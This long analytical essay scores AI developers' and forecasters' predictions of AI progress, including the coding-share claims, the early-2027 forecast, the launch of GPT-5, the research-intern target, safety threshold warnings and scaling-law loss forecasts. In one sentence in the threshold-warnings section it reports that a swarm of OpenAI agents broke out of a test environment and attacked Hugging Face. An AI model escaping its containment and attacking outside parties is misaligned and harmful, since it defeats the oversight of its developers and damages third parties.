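A forecast that comes true a year late is a modest failure, but the claims Anthropic's leaders made in the meantime are a worse problem. In January 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's claim that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code for its own new versions. Later that month, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, as saying the figure across the company was "pretty much 100%". In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the 90 percent forecast had "happened at Anthropic". He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. Three months after that interview, the company's own count put the AI-written share of its merged code at more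 than 80 percent.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more had included scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covered only lines merged to production. That explanation is fair, but Amodei did not mention scripts to Benioff, and a listener who thought he meant the code in Anthropic's products would have been wrong by about 40 percentage points.

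Amodei's remarks on productivity are even harder to reconcile. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported him as saying in October 2025 that teams at Anthropic were roughly ten times more productive. In February 2026 he told Patel that coding models gave "maybe" a 15 to 20 percent speed-up overall, up from maybe 5 percent six months earlier. The two statements may describe different things, since a team can produce ten times the code while the company gets to its next model only slightly sooner. Even so, a policymaker who heard only the October remark would have greatly overestimated how much AI was then speeding up AI research. Greenblatt, who guessed at the time that the gain for engineers was less than twofold, advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, but had no such complaint about the precise claims in Anthropic's safety documents.

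Amodei told Patel that people had read too much into the forecast. He called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and set out harder ones: 100 percent of the lines, then 90 percent of everything a software engineer does, then all of it, and eventually 90 percent less demand for engineers. Some critics had indeed misread the forecast as a prediction of mass layoffs. But calling the criterion weak is an odd defence of a forecast that failed, because a weak criterion should have been easier to meet on time.

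### What the miss is worth

Greenblatt also worked out how much credit the forecast should cost Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, so Amodei presumably thought it more likely than not that AI would get there within six. Greenblatt put the implied probability at 65 percent. Suppose a sceptic gave 30 percent. Merged code at Anthropic did not reach 90 percent in that time, and the two had given that outcome 35 and 70 percent:

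log₂ 0.70 − log₂ 0.35 = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Greenblatt thought his own margin would have been a little larger, so his probability must have been a little under 30 percent, which slightly supports the sceptic.

One bit is weak evidence. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the sceptic by two to one, and one success could cancel that, since Amodei would have gained log₂ (0.65/0.30), or about 1.1 bits, if this forecast had come true. It would take a run of independent misses to show that he habitually overstates. Ten like this one would put the odds at about a thousand to one in the sceptic's favour, but executives rarely make ten forecasts this specific. The second half of his prediction, that AI may be writing essentially all code in twelve months, can't be scored because he said "may".

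The score also leaves out what happened later. Greenblatt, who was sceptical of the forecast, estimated in October 2025 that a reasonable version of it would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. By the merged-code figures it took 14 to 18 months, so even Greenblatt was probably somewhat optimistic.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In the same month as the code forecast, Anthropic made a much bigger one in a written submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic said it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt, who quotes the submission in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, knew of no other AI company with an official date for such technology.

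*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats in full the definition of powerful AI from Amodei's 2024 essay, which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Besides Nobel-level ability and weeks of independent work, the definition requires a system that can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing. The system can use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, more skilfully than the most capable people, and asks for clarification only when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

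Greenblatt tried to turn that demanding list into something an outsider could check. He reasoned that such a system could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of a scientific laboratory in most fields, and handle the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from home. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as false. In late 2025 he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent.

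His main reason was that the trends were too slow. Extending METR's time horizons as they then stood gave about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at 80 percent reliability, and on tidy test tasks at that. Running a research programme alone for weeks is much harder. He also considered what might make progress beat the trend:

- AI might speed up AI research. He agreed that it would, but expected a large effect only once AI could do far more of the work than it could in 2025.
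- Companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result. He didn't expect this to lift progress above the trend.
- Time horizons might begin to grow faster than exponentially. To produce powerful AI by early 2027, that change would have had to arrive almost entirely within the next two doublings.
- Somebody might make a breakthrough in algorithms. Ones big enough to break the trend seemed to him to come about once a decade.

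He had more sympathy for an argument based on recent progress. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do any software engineering on its own, and now it was decent at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the job.

Progress was faster than Greenblatt had expected. Anthropic reported by June 2026 that METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for its model Mythos Preview, half a year ahead of the trend he had relied on. Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from seven. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Greenblatt had expected that by early 2027 AI might double the pace of research engineering, which is only one part of AI development.

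But a 6 percent forecast can rest on a trend that was too slow and still turn out right, because the definition asks for so much. The deadline has not passed. In early December 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Part of the forecast | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | Met, several times over |
| Matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Met in mathematics; laboratories are still testing what AI has proposed in biology |
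| Uses a computer as well as the best people | No sign of it early in the year, when Amodei named reliability at computer use as something still blocking deployment |
| Works alone for days or weeks | Met for some problems with checkable answers; unmet for Epoch AI's own work, by its standard for employees |
| Runs as millions of fast copies | Not shown; OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents at once |
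| Does AI research without people (Greenblatt's test) | Unmet |

The last row matters most, because Greenblatt expected research inside the AI companies to be the easiest part to judge. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development tasks in August, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026). By Anthropic's figures, that share had risen quickly from under 1 percent in February, but people still led about three quarters of the work. The November prospectus is consistent with that. In it, according to Europa Press, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't foresee being able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models by itself, without meaningful human oversight, if and when that becomes technically possible. Anthropic probably wouldn't have written "if" had it already built a country of geniuses. Amodei told Patel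 in February that everyone in Washington would know if one existed.

Some doubt remains because developers hold models back before releasing them. Anthropic could have a model in December that it had not described in November, and early 2027 gives it a few more months. But AI in early 2027 will still most likely be well ahead of what Greenblatt expected and well short of what Anthropic told the White House.

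### A faster date for the government

There is another reason to think the submission overstated, whatever happens in 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations in the same month, Amodei gave a slower timetable for recognisably the same technology, models at Nobel level in many fields that could do any remote work. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that they would arrive in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", or between March 2027 and March 2029. He must therefore have been less confident of seeing them by early 2027, perhaps well under 50 percent, yet the company told the government "we expect". Greenblatt noticed the same looseness in the company's other statements, some of which sounded like better than even odds and others like a substantial chance.

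The latest date in Amodei's forecast range has since moved later. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, and possibly much further. In an interview the next month, he told Patel his "hunch", at about 50/50, was one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Taken literally, his range ended in early 2027 in the submission, January 2028 in the essay and February 2029 in the interview. He was much more confident about the longer run, giving a 90 percent chance of powerful AI within ten years.

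Patel asked why, if Amodei believed this, Anthropic was buying less computing power than its rivals. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but couldn't tell how soon customers would pay for it. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, highlighted the relevant calculation: a company that bought enough computing power for tenfold revenue growth in a year would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold. Amodei's answer is coherent, and it means that Anthropic's spending is weak evidence of whether its leaders believed the early date.

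### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5 are harder to classify, because Sam Altman talked the model both down and up. In January 2024, more than a year and a half before the release, he told journalists at Davos that GPT-5 would "be okay". In another interview at the same meeting, he said it would be much smarter than earlier models. Almost any model would have fit one of these two descriptions. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, complained that he had spent 2023 promising products that would make GPT-4 "look very quaint" and was now lowering the expectations he had created.

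Sam Altman mostly talked up GPT-5 as its launch approached. In February 2025 he had described it soberly on X as a system that would combine OpenAI's existing technology, including its reasoning model o3. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he didn't understand, and that he had felt useless beside it. On August 6, the day before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. The next day he compared using GPT-5 to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject.

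Many users felt let down by GPT-5. thezvi wrote in *GPT-5* that everyone could agree OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped it "quite a bit". The company limited use of the model and removed older ones that people liked. The router, meant to send each question to a suitable version of GPT-5, was broken at first. People who tried the fast version judged every version by it, and some missed the flattery of the earlier GPT-4o. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it.

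Benchmarks give a different impression. Epoch AI found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on tests it chose because people cared about them at the time and the older model did poorly on them. METR's time horizon rose 36-fold in the roughly 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 25-fold in the roughly 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this measure progress did not slow, since the horizon doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and about every six in the second.

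Epoch AI acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. Choosing benchmarks is subjective, and a gain from 90 to 95 percent can be harder to achieve than one from 50 to 55. On three of the tests, Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4 and used a later version's score instead, which probably makes the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

Users' impressions of GPT-5 differed from its benchmark results largely because the baselines were different. The benchmark gains were measured from the GPT-4 of March 2023, but users in August 2025 were switching from later models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the improvement. If a 25-fold gain were spread evenly over five releases, each release would less than double the length of task a model can do. thezvi quotes one commentator who thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o3.

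So GPT-5 is good evidence that OpenAI oversold a launch, but poor evidence that it oversold the direction of the technology. Altman never gave a number or benchmark that the model could be checked against. Anyone who took his Death Star post to mean that the next day would bring a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was wrong, though he had done a lot to encourage that inference. His low-key remark at Davos turned out to be closer to how people felt.

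Overselling GPT-5 may have led people to underestimate what came next. thezvi wrote that people in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AI would not improve much more. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, said people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now. Thirteen months later, OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

### Musk's moving date

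Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has been bolder than Amodei or Altman. He wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". A month later he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected it around the end of 2025. In December 2024 he still thought that date was increasingly likely. At Davos in January 2026, just after that date had passed, he said it might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027.

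Musk's original forecast of AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2025 was about intelligence in general, and at that point no AI was better than every person at everything from running an office to planning an experiment. None was in early December 2026 either, so the forecast was off by at least eleven months. Musk revised it by moving the date a year. The phrase is vague enough to argue over, however, and there is some case for applying it to a model that settles a problem mathematicians have worked on for 90 years.

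### Were the forecasts only early?

Defenders of these forecasts say their main error was timing. In their view, Amodei got the month wrong, but he was right that AI would soon write most of the code, which mattered more. They argue that anyone who dismissed him in March 2025 and planned for programming to stay the same made a bigger mistake than he did.

| Forecast | Made | Latest date given | Outcome by early December 2026 | Months late |
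|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 percent of code (merged at Anthropic) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Between May and September 2026 | 8–12 |
| AI smarter than any human (Musk) | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Not yet | At least 11 |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet | Not due |
| AI does most or all of software engineering (Amodei) | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet | Not due |

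GPT-5 isn't in the table because OpenAI's teasers promised no particular ability by a particular date.

The code forecast fits the defence well, because it came true about a year late. Another of Amodei's forecasts needs no defence. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and in 2026 Patel agreed that Amodei had been right. Patel added that he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a system could also automate large parts of white-collar work.

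Musk's forecast fits less well. A forecaster who postpones the date by a year each time it arrives will eventually be right, however little he knows. Calling a forecast "early" only means something if the forecaster has said how late the event can be before he would admit to being wrong. Neither Musk nor Anthropic has said this, so Greenblatt had to supply the July 2027 cut-off for Anthropic.

Anyone who has to plan also needs to know how long the delays last, and one settled case is not enough to estimate that. Merged code took 14 to 18 months to reach a mark that Amodei had said was at most six months away. That can be measured as a delay of 8 to 12 months or as a wait two to three times as long as he allowed. The difference hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but it matters for powerful AI, which Anthropic placed about two years ahead. A delay of 8 to 12 months would mean arrival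 between late 2027 and early 2028, while a wait two to three times as long would mean arrival between 2029 and 2031.

The defence would be stronger if the errors were getting smaller, but it is too soon to know whether they are in 2026. The best test is Amodei's forecast at Davos in January that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. The early end of that range passed in July. In September Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but engineers were still directing and reviewing the work, and choosing what to build is part of the job. Amodei had already given a longer estimate in February, when he told Patel that end-to-end coding was one or two years away. The Davos forecast will have been on time if AI can do all this by January 2027, but if it takes until early 2028, this will be another forecast that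 was about a year late.

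## The case that accuracy depends on the kind of statement

Ryan Greenblatt criticized Amodei's code forecast but still trusted the precise statements in Anthropic's safety documents. A third view of the record extends this distinction to the whole industry. It holds that developers are fairly accurate when they make precise, near-term statements that their own staff can check, but unreliable when an executive is talking to an interviewer. If that is right, the average direction of their errors matters little compared with whether a statement is a dated target, a warning in a safety document, an engineer's extrapolation or a guess on a podcast.

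### The automated research intern

OpenAI's best-known dated target comes from a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Sam Altman as saying "we think it is plausible that by September of next year" the company would have an intern-level research assistant. He thought a "legitimate AI researcher" was plausible by March 2028. In a written summary, Altman called these internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and added that OpenAI "may totally fail". A reporter for The Information took the intern target as a firmer claim, a "very specific prediction" by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The public therefore heard the same target, with the same date, described as a possibility, a goal and a prediction.

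On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had reported that task length in March, so OpenAI did not invent it after the fact. However, the definition no longer included the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

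Three weeks later, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, Altman told a developers' conference that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within twelve months. He was describing as a prediction what had been called only "plausible" before it happened. If OpenAI had missed, it could have pointed to the words "plausible" and "may totally fail". A company's record will always look good if it counts such hedged statements as predictions only when they come true.

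The most widely reported evidence was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, or about 25 agent-hours per eight-hour day. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had counted effort, so a day of failed agent work added as much to the figure as a day of successful work.

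The success rates are more relevant to the goal. OpenAI grouped its researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them, and from January to July the agents' success rates generally rose in several of these groups. An AI classifier decided which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI left out attempts with uncertain outcomes. Someone had still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At the September conference, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company's models were finishing more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

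Those two figures concern tasks that take a day or less, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days. The definition also doesn't set a required success rate. A model that finishes 35 percent of day-long tasks alone would meet a one-in-three threshold but not the one-in-two threshold used for METR's time horizon. OpenAI also didn't specify how much human direction a model could need and still count as an intern.

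Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and then grading itself. Gear Live thought the numbers were probably accurate, and OpenAI volunteered the intervention rate even though it weakens the company's case. But OpenAI decided what every loose term in the definition meant, and nobody outside the company could rerun the test. The nearest outside check is Epoch AI's from November, in which no model met the standard for employees on any of Epoch's own tasks. That standard is higher than the one for interns, though, and Epoch's work differs from OpenAI's.

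On a lenient reading, OpenAI was on time or a little early. In July one of its senior researchers, Noam Brown, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, which would make OpenAI up to two months early. On a strict reading, which requires the model to do multi-day tasks with little help, OpenAI has not published enough to judge whether it was on time.

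### Threshold warnings

Developers' forecasts should be most accurate when they warn that a model will soon reach a capability threshold, because developers are often testing the next model while they write. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards. On June 18, 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology. A model at that level could give meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's o3 model was still below that level.

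The post gave no date, but Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) gave an approximate one, "imminent", in its headline, and this was correct. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. It has since treated other models the same way, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

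Anthropic gave a similar warning four months before OpenAI, in the system card (safety report) released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the third of its safety levels, which is for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safety measures, as Dataconomy reported. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those measures.

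In its December 2025 cybersecurity warning, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of capability, which roughly means being able to build working attacks on well-defended systems through unreported flaws. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as the first to reach that level.

Then a model went past the level in the warning. On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, the top level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, less than four weeks later. OpenAI at first reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The December warning was right about High, but anyone who had prepared only for High would have had too few safeguards within eight months. Before the release,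 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

| Warning | Date | Model that followed | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: next model may need level-3 safeguards | February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months | Came true, as a precaution |
| OpenAI: High in biology | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 1 month | Came true, as a precaution |
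| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 2 months | Came true, as a precaution; Astra reached Critical by September |
| Anthropic: "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster AI research | November 2026 | None yet | None, if Cotra is right | Possibly late |

Three warnings came true, one may have come late, and none has failed. That is a much better record than the executives' forecasts, but the scoring is generous because it counts a company's own decision to apply the stricter rules as a success. In all three cases, the company made that decision because it could not rule the ability out, without having shown that the model had it. OpenAI admitted in the biology post that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would actually make a weapon.

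The case is firmer for hacking. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, the model turned 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests itself, but it also reported 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox to the browser's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla had no part in OpenAI's rating and no reason to flatter the company, and by OpenAI's account it classed the flaws as high severity and began to fix them.

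None of the four warnings had a deadline, so none could have failed outright. A false warning is also cheap. Suppose an unnecessary one costs a company 1 unit of trouble and a missing one costs 20. The company should then warn whenever

20p > 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model reaches the level. That means warning at anything above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Readers of such a company's documents would see many false alarms, and should.

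So far, none of the warnings in these cases has proved false. If each of the first three had had only a 30 percent chance of coming true, all three would have done so less than 3 percent of the time. Either the companies warn only when they are already fairly sure, or they assign the ratings as readily as they issue the warnings. Both explanations have some merit. OpenAI runs its danger tests during training, so when it gave its warning in June 2025, it may well have had early results from the model it released in July. In that case, the warning was closer to a report than to a forecast. But a rating burdens a company more than a warning does. It can delay a launch, and OpenAI had to tell Astra's users that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, so the companies have some reason not to assign a rating casually.

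### Predicting loss from smaller runs

The most exact forecasts come from engineers, who must plan an expensive training run before they see its result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the classic example. A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is the log score with the sign reversed, so a lower loss is better.

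OpenAI trained a series of small models by GPT-4's methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is the amount of computation as a fraction of GPT-4's. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. With the invented values a = 0.5, b = −0.1 and c = 0.7, a model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation has a loss of 0.5 × 2.51 + 0.7, or about 1.96. For the full run, C is 1 and the forecast is a + c, or 1.2. OpenAI made its real forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was almost exactly on the curve.

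It tried something similar for an ability that people can recognize. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, on average over the problems,

−log(pass rate) ≈ αC^−k,

with α and k positive. Suppose a model with a thousandth of the computation typically passes 10 percent of the time, and k is 0.2. The left side is then 2.30 for the small model. It falls by a factor of 1000^0.2, or about 4, to 0.58 for the large one, which means a pass rate of 56 percent. A smooth curve in the formula can therefore look like a leap to users.

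OpenAI registered these coding forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and says that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

A task called Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still and so underestimated it, because GPT-4 reversed the trend.

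This is weak evidence about public forecasts because OpenAI published the predictions together with the outcomes. Nobody outside the company could have used them beforehand or knows what else it predicted.

### Why a good forecast of loss can miss the ability

A fall in a model's loss does not reliably predict its test scores. On multiple-choice tests, the difficulty comes from the probabilities that models give to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 30 to 40 percent, but raises its probability for the most likely wrong answer from 25 to 45 percent. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

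Reinforcement learning opened a much wider gap. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common measure for deciding when developers should slow down. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But it leaves out what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. His figures for four OpenAI models show how much that omits:

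| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's in-house capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An engineer who forecast o3's loss perfectly, and assumed that models with equal loss have equal ability, would have expected o3 to match GPT-4o's score, but o3 scored 22 points higher. The engineer would also have expected GPT-4.5 to outscore o3, but it scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

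Those models could be special cases, since they come from the years when reasoning models were new. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied a broader set, reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a forecaster who tracks only loss will miss about half of the progress.

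Even loss is predictable only while the methods stay the same. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old pace and under five months at the new one. A forecaster at OpenAI who extended the old line in November 2025, when the company wrote of "very small discoveries", would have predicted far too slow a fall, even with correct arithmetic.

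Pachocki also made a new forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Outsiders will be able to check when a model reaches that loss, but not whether its capabilities are "transformative", because the term is imprecise. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki concedes in his post, including that nobody knows the floor, the c in OpenAI's old formula.

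### Does the pattern survive a fair comparison?

The cases do not support the simplest version of the third view, that official documents are reliable and spoken remarks are not. Altman announced the research-intern target in a livestream, and OpenAI says it met the target on time. In carefully considered policy papers, OpenAI forecast small discoveries, which was far too low for mathematics, and Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, which looks too high.

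A short horizon explains more of the accuracy. The threshold warnings came one to three months ahead, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss after the training run had started. But Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and he was wrong, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

The interview remarks that get scored are also an unrepresentative sample. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. If so, a remark that the next model will be "a big leap" can't be scored as right or wrong. Most interview remarks are this vague, so they are left out of any scored record. The ones that remain have a number and a date, which also makes them the easiest to get wrong. Had Amodei said only that AI would write most code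 before long, he would have been right, but nobody would have scored the remark. Forecasts in safety documents, by contrast, can hardly turn out false, because they use words such as "upcoming" and "may".

Much of the difference between Amodei's famous miss and OpenAI's famous hit comes from who decided whether the forecast had come true. If Amodei had been free to define "the code" after the deadline, as OpenAI was free to decide how much help an intern may have, he could have counted throwaway scripts at Anthropic, and his forecast would have been at most about four months late. If OpenAI had needed Epoch AI to certify its intern on multi-day tasks, it might well have missed its September target.

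Companies don't always measure in their own favor, though. Anthropic's own count of merged code showed that Amodei had been wrong. The GPT-4 extrapolation was also a real achievement, because OpenAI could not reinterpret the final loss once it had chosen the test data. The pattern seems to be real for a narrow class of statements, those about a quantity that the company already measures, under methods it isn't about to change. The public mostly wants to know other things, such as when AI will find new drugs or do a whole job, and the developers' precise forecasts of loss have been little help with those.

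OpenAI's next dated target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, could be a fairer test than the intern target was. When someone asked Altman in October 2025 about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, he offered this goal instead and said OpenAI would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. If the company publishes the definition, the tasks and the pass mark well before the date, and lets someone else run the test, outsiders could score the result. OpenAI had a similar idea in 2023, when it wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to register predictions across various abilities before training large models.

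## How surveys and forecasting platforms have done

Outsiders were registering predictions about AI years before OpenAI planned to, and enof their deadlines have passed to show whether they tend to predict too much or too little progress. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the estimates and found that the overall timing looked "just right", at least at first glance. Later groups forecast scores on named tests, which makes it easier to see whether a forecast was too high or too low.

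### Metaculus questions from 2019

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had a clear answer, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the forecasts had predicted too much progress or too little.

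Metaculus gave each forecast as a range of values with probabilities, so Prieto could work out the percentile at which each result fell. For example, if Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that a score would be below 70, and the score was 70, the result fell at the 80th percentile. If the forecasts were unbiased, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with half above the 50th.

Over all 69 questions, forecasters' errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

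The benchmark result matters most for judging forecasts of what AI can do, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends partly on when conference deadlines fall. Prieto also warned that most of the questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

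The forecasts weren't especially good in either direction. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. If their spreads had been right, it would have fallen below the 10th only a quarter as often as between the 10th and 50th.

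### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biology. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they stopped updating their answers on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

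Four of the questions about AI now have answers. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the last column is the difference in log score.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts' lead, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
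| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

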